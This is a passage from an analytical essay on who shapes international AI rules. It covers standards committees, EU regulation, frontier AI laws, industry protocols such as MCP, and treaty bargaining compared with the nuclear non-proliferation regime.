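The work also takes a lot of time over several years. If a working group held 45 two-hour calls and two week-long meetings a year, each expert would spend about 500 hours in meetings over three years. That is about three months of full-time work, not counting time spent reading drafts. A large company can pay several employees to do this, while a small charity may struggle to send one.

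Large companies can also take part through several countries at once. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), an Australian report, gives the example of an American company whose experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could each join a different national delegation. ISO and IEC count participation by country, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

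Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, is the clearest example of a company's influence in JTC 1. JTC 1 had a fast track for specifications that an outside organisation had already written, which remained in its later rules (ISO/IEC, 2024). In 2007 the industry association Ecma International used the fast track to submit Microsoft's format, which ran to about 6,000 pages. In the first vote, only 53 percent of participating members were in favour, and 26 percent of all votes were against.

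Before that vote, a Microsoft employee in Sweden had offered business partners benefits for joining the Swedish committee and supporting the format. The Swedish standards body cancelled its vote after finding that one participant had voted twice. After changes to the text, the format passed in March 2008 with 75 percent of participating members in favour. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed and lost. The rules stopped the first draft, but Microsoft got most of what it wanted within months.

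### How a voluntary standard gets force

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires governments to base their product rules on international standards, if suitable ones exist. Peru used this rule against the European Union (EU), which allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for related fish. The WTO's judges ruled for Peru in 2002 and rejected the EU's argument that an international standard counts only if the standards body adopted it by consensus.

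This rule has limited force for AI. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a medical scanner with built-in AI but probably not to a chatbot that runs on foreign servers. The WTO has also had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A government that loses a case can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

Governments can also abuse the rule. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China can get a domestic standard approved by a weaker international body and then require it at home as an "international" standard, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage.

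Buyers can make a standard compulsory in practice without a new law. If a health ministry accepts bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company without one cannot win the contract. Such requirements favour large suppliers. If certification costs $100,000, it equals 10 percent of annual revenue for a company with sales of $1 million, but 0.01 percent for one with sales of $1 billion.

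### Agreeing to agree, but on whose standard?

Two countries may both want a common standard and still fight over which one to choose. The political scientist Stephen Krasner analysed this kind of conflict in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Suppose A and B each have a standard of their own:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B's standard | 2 | 3 |
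| Each uses its own | 0 | 0 |

If both use A's standard, B has no reason to abandon it, because B's payoff would drop from 2 to 0. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors. The difficulty is choosing between the two standards, and Krasner argues that power usually settles this.

Suppose A has a large home market and could earn 2.4 without an agreement. A will refuse B's standard, which would give it only 2. B would get nothing alone, so it accepts A's standard and A gets 3. A gets the standard it prefers because it could do without an agreement, even though it never has to.

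If each could earn 2.4 alone, neither will accept the other's standard. They may then use separate standards and earn 4.8 in total instead of 5. A side payment could prevent this. If both use A's standard and A pays B 0.5, each earns 2.5. Any payment between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave neither worse off than it would be alone. In practice, A might offer a free patent licence or put some of B's technology into the standard.

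Europe failed to reach such a deal on colour television in the 1960s. France and the Soviet Union chose one system, while West Germany and Britain chose another, so manufacturers had to make different sets for different countries.

Krasner describes several ways a strong state can use power in these conflicts. It can decide who takes part, move first so that others have to adapt, threaten to withhold something unrelated, or act alone. The United States, for example, photographed other countries from satellites despite their objections, because it didn't need their help. Weaker states had more say over radio frequencies, because any country could interfere with its neighbours' signals.

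China seems increasingly able to act alone in AI. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by Europe's standards expert in China, a Chinese standards official said the country was moving towards developing its own chips, models and tests. Chinese experts were also writing seven national documents on how AI agents identify, find and communicate with each other. If Chinese agents worked well together under these rules, China would lose less by refusing a foreign standard, and less still if members of its World AI Cooperation Organization also used them.

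The model fits standards that let products work together, but it fits safety standards less well, because a developer that skips an expensive test saves money even if every other developer runs it. Safety standards therefore need enforcement as well as agreement.

### Why good organisation helps

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that countries do best in setting international standards when their domestic system fits the international one. Having the largest economy and the leading AI companies does not guarantee the United States influence in a standards committee.

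ISO and IEC accept one position from each country. Germany has a central standards body that hears about foreign proposals early, collects the views of German companies and sends a single reply. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards, often in competition with each other. ANSI has accredited more than 200 of them, according to the United States Studies Centre. An American company may therefore learn of an international draft only when it is already hard to change.

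Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe. American companies tended to get involved later than European ones in writing international product standards and were less successful at changing them. The companies judged their own success, so their answers could partly reflect how satisfied they were.

In international accounting standards, by contrast, the United States had a single national body, and Americans were more influential than most Europeans. This makes it less likely that American companies do badly in ISO and IEC just because they are careless or uninterested.

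China has organised for SC 42 much as Büthe and Mattli would recommend. It has a national committee that mirrors SC 42, and more than 400 people attended its meetings in December 2025, according to SESEC. European countries are less coordinated than they look, and Hennessy and Mügge report that the European Commission itself complains about this.

### How much influence does China have?

The United States Studies Centre compiled two decades of figures on ISO and IEC:

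| China's role | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership posts in ISO | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) |
| ISO committees with China as a participating member | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) |
| Committee secretariats in IEC | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) |

China now participates in more ISO committees than any major Western country, while American participation has fallen slightly since 2017. But China ranked only third in ISO leadership posts in 2023. In the IEC it ranked sixth, far behind Germany with 38 secretariats and the United States with 27. OECD members, mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of ISO's leadership posts. China also has a smaller share of posts than one would expect from its patents and scientific articles, though government subsidies may inflate its patent count.

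China has more than 100 registered experts in SC 42, according to SESEC, and Chinese experts lead the working groups on data and on computing methods. Counting posts and experts doesn't show whose ideas end up in the text, so the documents themselves are more useful evidence.

Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents by December 2025 and were leading five more, together about 13 percent of the committee's 82 standards. Only two of the six are full international standards. Two are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements, and two are technical specifications, which need less agreement than a full standard. Their subjects include data quality, the controllability of AI systems and computing hardware.

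This is a substantial contribution, but it falls well short of control. Even when a country leads a project, other countries can change the draft and vote against it.

One of the unfinished Chinese-led projects gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are contributing to it while drafting a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They plan to borrow the international framework but change so much of the content that the Chinese standard will probably not count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard first. China can therefore influence an international standard without intending to follow it closely.

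Sheehan and Feldgoise give several reasons why the counts overstate China's control. Committees look for consensus, so one country can't easily force a bad standard through, and companies can ignore one that passes. Each country's vote also counts for less as more countries join. ISO/IEC JTC 1 had 36 national bodies according to its *JTC1 Strategic Business Plan 2022* (2023) and 47 according to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), so each country's share of a full vote fell from 2.8 to 2.1 percent.

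Sheehan and Feldgoise also read 15 submissions that American industry groups and other private organisations sent to the US government in 2021. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two others said the problem existed. Some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of losing business in China. Some abuses have been documented, however. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal.

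This evidence is a few years old, and better evidence is hard to get. ISO and IEC don't publish how countries vote or what they propose, so outsiders can't compare what China asked for with what it got.

### The ITU and the IEEE

China has more influence in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Its standards arm has 193 member states, more than 800 companies and over 150 academic institutions. Governments take part directly rather than through a national standards body. Under its most common procedure, a draft can pass without a vote if nobody comments within a month.

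The United States Studies Centre cites a study that found Chinese companies' share of yearly contributions to ITU standards rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021. Contributions are only proposals and other documents that members submit. China has paid companies for each proposal, which encouraged many weak ones, and some Western companies have stopped taking part or ignore the results.

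Submitting many proposals also doesn't guarantee success on important questions. From 2019, Huawei promoted New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the ITU. Western governments and many engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt it.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association, wrote the standards behind Wi-Fi and has also published standards on AI ethics. People and companies join it directly. India supplied nearly 19 percent of its members in 2023 but held no leadership posts in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 2024. A country can therefore have many engineers in one standards organisation and little weight in another.

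The IEEE must also obey American law. In May 2019, after the United States restricted trade with Huawei, the IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing its papers, then reversed the decision within days. Export rules have reduced American influence too, because some American experts had to leave standards projects that included blacklisted Chinese organisations. In 2022 the US government introduced an exemption to make participation easier.

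### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves many details to standards written by CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. If the European Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it has met the corresponding requirements. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the requirements.

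More than 1,000 experts take part in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards by the end of April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

The committee missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC paused the usual consensus process for six of the most delayed drafts and gave them to a small drafting group. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented and report that American and European standards bodies expressed concern. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

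JTC 21 could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001. Two of its members told Hennessy and Mügge that the international standard mainly addresses risks to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. JTC 21 is therefore writing a different text for Europe. The EU can reject an unsuitable international standard because companies want to sell in its large market.

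The Commission has said that it is taking part in JTC 21's work "much more than usual", and its officials follow the discussions. It also plans to assess the finished standards itself, a job it normally leaves to independent consultants.

There is a good argument for the Commission intervening, because a standard on bias has to settle how much unfairness is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. But if the Commission overrides the committee too often, experts may stop giving their time, and other countries may trust European standards less. Hennessy and Mügge think this could damage the whole European standards system. The Commission would have less reason to intervene if lawmakers settled more of the political questions in the law.

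### Large firms, civil society and poorer countries

Civil society groups say that large technology companies have too much influence in JTC 21 and that its work lacks transparency. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the standards are developed in September 2025. An inquiry doesn't prove the complaint, and the companies' influence is hard to measure because JTC 21's meetings are confidential.

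EU law gives certain groups representing workers, consumers and small businesses a right to take part, and the EU helps pay for it. But international committees can refuse them, and some ISO and IEC committees have rejected the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, according to Hennessy and Mügge. SC 42 has admitted both, along with Consumers International, according to ISO. All three can join discussions and comment on drafts, but they can't vote.

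Poorer countries can vote if they join, but few take part regularly. In 2024 the average country outside the OECD and China actively participated in fewer than 2 percent of the IEC's committees, according to the United States Studies Centre. Together these countries held about 1 percent of its leadership posts. India held none, though it publishes more scientific and engineering articles than any country except China and the United States.

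A country that takes no part in writing a standard may still have to pay to comply with it. Research cited by the United States Studies Centre found that the spread of ISO 9000, a popular family of quality management standards, generally increased trade. Countries that already used many standards gained most, while those with few faced higher compliance costs. AI standards could have a similar effect. If a data quality standard is written for clinics with detailed electronic health records, a clinic in rural Kenya may fail an audit even if its AI works well for its patients.

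### What the standards leave out

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks, but not to run any particular test for the most dangerous abilities of frontier AI. It doesn't specify how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, what result should stop a release, or how to keep an agent inside a test environment. A company could meet all the standard's requirements and still have an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

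The ten areas in the Commission's request don't fill this gap, because they concern high-risk uses and the AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Chinese-led guidance on generative AI may help, but companies can decline to follow its recommendations.

It may be too early for detailed standards on some of these subjects. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and a standard that names one test encourages developers to train their models to pass it. But waiting leaves each company to choose its own tests and decide what counts as passing. In a takeoff, a standard that takes three years to write could apply to models that nobody uses any more.

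Government AI safety institutes, such as the British one that helped test Fable 5, can work faster. Britain opened the first such institute in 2023 and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Institutes from several countries have also run the same tests on the same models to learn how much the results depend on the language and the set-up. A standards committee needs this kind of evidence before it can require a test.

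The institutes can't make their methods binding, and they usually need developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. They can still influence what standards committees adopt. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began a "zero drafts" project in 2025. NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary text on a subject such as AI testing, and offers it to standards committees as a starting point. SC 42 may therefore begin with an American draft, even though the United States has only one vote on the committee.

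## Rules that spread through markets and company practice

A rule can also spread abroad without a vote in any international committee. If the EU requires safer toys, it may be cheaper for a factory in Shenzhen to make all its toys to the European standard than to run two production lines. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) named this influence after the city where the EU makes its rules. The EU needs no treaty or threat of sanctions, because it only sets the terms for selling to its own population.

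Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in places where no law requires them to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect. A company that already follows an EU rule everywhere loses little if its home government copies the rule, and it gains if local rivals then have to comply too.

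### When a company applies one rule everywhere

Suppose an AI developer earns $5 billion a year in Europe. If following the EU's rules there costs it $200 million, it will stay. Offering the European version to the rest of the world would cost another $100 million, mainly because some customers dislike the tighter safeguards. Maintaining a separate version for other markets would cost $300 million, so the developer sells the European version everywhere. If a separate version cost only $20 million, it would sell the European version only in Europe.

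Siegmann and Anderljung adapt Bradford's conditions for such an effect. They apply to frontier AI as follows:

- Market size. The EU has about 450 million people, and the leading developers sell worldwide. Most will put up with a good deal of regulation to keep those customers, though in 2024 Meta withheld some new Llama models from Europe because it found the rules unpredictable.
- Strict rules. A company that already meets a tougher rule at home has nothing to change. The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU's duties on frontier models.
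- Regulatory capacity. The EU needs enough specialists to write workable rules and notice when a developer breaks them, and AI companies compete for the same people.
- Customers who can't leave. EU law covers a model sold in Europe wherever the developer trained it. It has much less hold over a model that a company keeps for its own research, which might be the most important kind in a takeoff.
- Costly separate versions. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, but writing an extra report about it is cheap.

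The last condition is the most disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides. Data protection law made companies rebuild their databases, which left them little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. Some researchers think AI rules will spread less, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe. Others reply that the EU's safety measures for frontier models apply to the model itself. Whether a rule spreads probably depends on what it requires. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve gas will refuse them in Brazil too, but a developer that sends a risk report to Brussels need not send it anywhere else.

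### Checking the forecast

When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply several of its requirements for high-risk systems outside Europe. They were most confident about this category, which includes medical devices and some software for managing workers. Officials at the time estimated that the requirements would add 6 to 10 percent to development spending, and another study's estimate was as high as 17 percent.

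Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the duties. Duties for uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical scanners, will start on 2 August 2028.

They were less sure about what the final Act calls general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. Developers' duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion.

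Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer signed. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to everyone.

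It is hard to tell how much the EU changed what the leading signatories do outside the EU, because most of them already had safety policies and tested their models for dangerous abilities. The signatures may therefore support the forecast less than they appear to.

The evidence on governments is better, and it shows little copying so far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU itself, up to 30 July 2026. They found 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, covering risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent are binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

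Other governments have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk systems, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on developers, but none of the bills had passed by July. One expert described the Chilean government's text as closely modelled on the EU's. Universities, businesses and civil society groups all opposed the Chilean text at public hearings.

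South Korea's rules come closest to the EU's. Both use the amount of computing used to train a model to help decide which models face extra duties. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the extra duties in the EU, unless its developer could rebut the presumption, but not in South Korea. Schwab and colleagues report in their abstract that they found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed results include one in South Korea.

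The mapping covers what official documents require, but practice can be stricter. The sample includes no binding law from Japan, but a Japanese expert said companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington Effect" unlikely because American legislation would probably be less strict than the EU's. The export order of June 2026 had this effect without new legislation, leading Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and then add a filter for users in every country. Separate versions were impractical, which was one of the conditions expected to favour the EU.

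### From company promise to law

Many of the ideas in frontier AI laws came from AI companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with particular abilities. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one.

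The EU's code then required signatories with the most powerful models to have such a framework and to report to the Commission's AI Office on each of these models. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

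The companies seem to have shaped California's law at least as much as the EU did. The law's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms that Schwab and colleagues note have no direct counterpart in EU law.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the figure of 10²⁶ to decide which developers had to report to the government. According to the White House (2024), the order built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the same figure appears in the Californian and Korean rules. This doesn't prove that anyone copied it, though using an existing figure spares drafters from having to argue for a new one.

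A law based on a company's own framework adds little to that company's costs. Suppose a developer already spends $30 million a year on tests and reports. If a new law requires the same tests and reports in the same format, the developer might pay $1 million more, while a rival that has done neither would pay the full $31 million.

The company also keeps some control over what the law requires of it. California makes a developer follow its published framework, but the developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. It is easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise than a vague one, so the law may encourage vague promises.

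Companies can also change drafts that others write. In May 2026, a draft US executive order allowed the government 90 days to review certain frontier models. Trump delayed signing it after industry objections, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the signed order.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out the four things each company undertook to have:

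1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

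The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court as a contract or regulation, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its four undertakings set no test for models to pass and no penalty for companies that ignore them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump also suggested a committee to oversee the industry, but Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found it unclear whether the committee's decisions would have any force.

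The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If Congress did so, the law would again be based on practices the companies had already accepted.

### Should companies write the rules?

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, and they often discover new dangers first. Six companies can also agree on a short text in far less time than the three years an international standard may take. In a takeoff, adopting a rough rule early might be more useful than waiting for a careful one.

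A developer has reason to want lenient rules, because other people bear much of the harm. Even honest employees may come to prefer tests their models can pass. The developer also controls what outsiders learn, as Australia found after the Medicare breach. Outside auditors help only if their findings reach someone who can act on them, and under the accord the findings go to the company's own board.

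Government rules often have the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing, of which 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. Companies could reasonably propose the tests if a government chose the pass mark and punished cheating, but few governments are equipped to do that yet.

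### How AI agents connect to tools

Some rules that AI systems follow, such as protocols for connecting to other software, are set without government involvement. An AI agent that books a trip has to connect to a calendar, an airline and a payment service. If ten AI applications and a thousand tools each had their own way of connecting, developers might have to write 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they need to add support only once for each application and each tool, or 1,010 times in total.

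Anthropic introduced such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. About a year later, more than 10,000 public servers used it, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. These servers are programs that offer tools or data to AI applications. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also support MCP, which makes it a de facto standard.

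Design choices in a protocol can affect safety as much as a regulation does. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote tool to check whether an agent had permission to use it, and the designers added one in March 2025. The specification also recommends that applications ask users before running a tool, but the protocol can't enforce this.

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. The Stack reported that eight members, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, had each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and approval of new projects. Google can easily afford that sum, but a small software company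 in Nairobi could hardly do so.

The fee doesn't buy control over the text of the protocol. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP but probably kept a good deal of influence, because the lead maintainers came from Anthropic and the company said that the maintainers would go on running the protocol as before. A dissatisfied rival can copy the code and start its own version, which limits how far anyone can abuse that influence.

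The US government wants American companies to lead the development of standards for AI agents. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. Its aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Chinese experts are writing their own national documents on how agents communicate, so the world may end up with two sets of protocols.

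### A better model or earlier adoption?

Early adoption probably helps a company set a protocol more than a small lead in capability does. Suppose a hotel chain will support only one protocol. Protocol A reaches AI applications with 60 million users. Protocol B reaches applications with 20 million users, but it comes with a better model that completes 5 percent more bookings. If each user of A is worth $1 a year to the chain, A is worth $60 million and B $21 million. The better model would change the chain's choice only if the two protocols reached nearly the same number of users, as they might at the beginning.

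A company can have an early start and a large audience and still fail to set a standard. OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, when it had both the best model and the most users, and dropped them about a year later. Microsoft, its main partner, had adopted the plugin format, but OpenAI's big rivals had not. Anthropic, which had far fewer users, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) twenty months after the plugins, and OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within six months.

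GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's rapid growth partly to its openness from the start. GitHub has an interest in this explanation because its owner, Microsoft, is a paying member of the foundation, but the failure of the plugins makes it plausible. Claude was also popular in late 2024 with programmers, who built the first MCP tools, so a lead in coding may have helped. A single success isn't enough evidence to tell which of these mattered most.

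A very large lead could give a company much more influence over protocols. If a takeoff left one company with the only agents able to run a factory or design a drug, toolmakers would support whatever protocol those agents used. But agents that capable could probably also write their own connectors within minutes, which would make any common protocol easier to replace.

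## How capability turns into weight in treaty negotiations

A company gains by adopting a protocol that its rivals use, but it has much less reason to limit the power of its models, especially if its rivals don't. A government can impose such a limit at home, but a limit that applies in every country requires a treaty, and no treaty binds a state that refuses to join. A state therefore has weight in the negotiations when the others need its signature more than it needs theirs.

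The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is an unusually exact example. It could take effect only if the developed countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 percent, pulled out in 2001. Russia, with 17 percent, could then keep the treaty from taking effect by itself, because the other developed countries accounted for only 47 percent. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

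The United States could undermine a treaty limiting AI training by staying out of it, because about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power is on its territory. Norway's absence from the same treaty would have little effect.

The power to block a treaty gives a state less leverage if it would suffer badly without one. If the United States expects to win an AI race safely, it can demand a lot because it would do very well without a treaty. It could demand less if its leaders thought the race would probably end in catastrophe, even if it had the world's best models.

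States that can check whether others are complying also have weight. In 1993, American satellite photographs helped persuade the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to demand an inspection of hidden nuclear waste sites in North Korea. A country without satellites or spies has to rely on others to tell it who is cheating, and it usually can't do much to punish a cheat.

### Joining because the old choice has gone

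In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that a state can join an agreement voluntarily and still be worse off than before anyone proposed it. This happens when other states have "go-it-alone power", his term for the ability to profitably go ahead without that state.

Suppose three countries each get 10 units of benefit under present arrangements. Two of them make an agreement that gives them 14 each and leaves the third with 6 if it stays out and 8 if it joins. The third country joins, although it would have preferred to keep its 10, because that option is no longer available.

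One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After the United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in 1988, Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada, so it had more reason to want its own agreement. The number of countries that sign a treaty is therefore poor evidence that it is good for all of them. If the United States and China agreed to sell AI chips only to members of a new treaty, most countries would probably join, whatever they thought of the terms.

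### Why a lasting treaty is harder to negotiate

Political scientists often argue that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. James Fearon accepts this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), but points out that the same expectation also makes states bargain harder, because it is worth holding out for better terms if they will have to live with them for decades.

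Suppose two countries are arguing over two versions of a treaty that would expire in 20 years. Each would gain $3 billion a year from its own version and $2 billion from the other's. A country that gives in today gets $40 billion in all. If it holds out for a year, it loses that year's benefit, so it gets $57 billion if the other side then gives in and $38 billion if it gives in itself. Holding out is worth more on average if the other side has more than about an 11 percent chance of giving in. If both countries reason this way, they may argue for years.

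If the treaty expires in three years, giving in today is worth $6 billion. Holding out for a year is worth at most the same, so there is no gain in waiting.

Negotiators can make a treaty easier to agree on by giving it a short term, a review after a few years or an easy exit, but each of these also makes it easier to abandon. The prospect of an AI takeoff makes agreement harder still. If most of the gains from AI lie some years ahead, a state loses little by delaying a year, and slightly better terms could be worth an enormous amount later.

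### How many states have to agree

Under consensus, any state can block a decision. Suppose 128 states are negotiating and each independently has a 1 percent chance of finding the text unacceptable. The chance that no state objects is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. In practice small states often give way under pressure, so the veto is most useful to states that can ignore pressure. In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document of a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

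Majority voting shifts weight to the many states that don't have the technology, but they can't make the states that do have it join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no state that has them has signed it. The 1997 treaty against landmines, which Canada and its partners negotiated outside the UN's consensus process, was more successful. More than 160 states joined, and use of the mines fell sharply for many years, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

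A small founding group can write the rules first and admit others later. This speeds up negotiations, but latecomers have to accept terms that suited the founders. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It now has more than 50 parties, but only 29 take part in decisions, because a newcomer gets a say only after doing substantial research in Antarctica. Influence over the treaty therefore depends partly on a state's capability to do research there.

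### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the usual model for an AI treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva, wrote the first full draft and submitted it as identical texts in August 1967.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promised not to give the weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. In return, they kept their own weapons and got fewer nuclear rivals.

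The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they got the same promise from their neighbours and a right to civilian nuclear technology. They also got the promise to negotiate on disarmament moved from the preamble of the superpowers' draft to the main text. After Italy and others objected to the treaty's unlimited term, it was cut to 25 years. That fits Fearon's argument that states worry most about terms they can't escape. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

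Non-nuclear states that could have built a bomb had more weight than those that couldn't. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and feared that inspectors would pass on commercial secrets. They ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1975 and 1976, after the IAEA had agreed to limit where its inspectors could go and to concentrate on sites that governments had declared. Under those rules, Iraq later ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member in good standing, and inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

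Most states had no prospect of building a bomb, so by joining they gave up little and gained some assurance about their neighbours. American allies had the protection of American weapons. Some states came under pressure, including South Korea, which ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up a secret weapons programme.

The treaty now has 190 or 191 members, depending on whether one counts North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did alliances and the cost of building a bomb. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers still have their weapons, but the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because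 of decisions and agreements between Washington and Moscow.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI would place the heaviest burden on the United States and China, which would have to halt their leading companies' work on it and admit inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead put most of the burden on the states that had least to give up. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer comparison, because both sides cut their own weapons and inspected each other. But those two countries were roughly equal at the time, whereas the United States now believes it is ahead in AI and would be giving up a lead.

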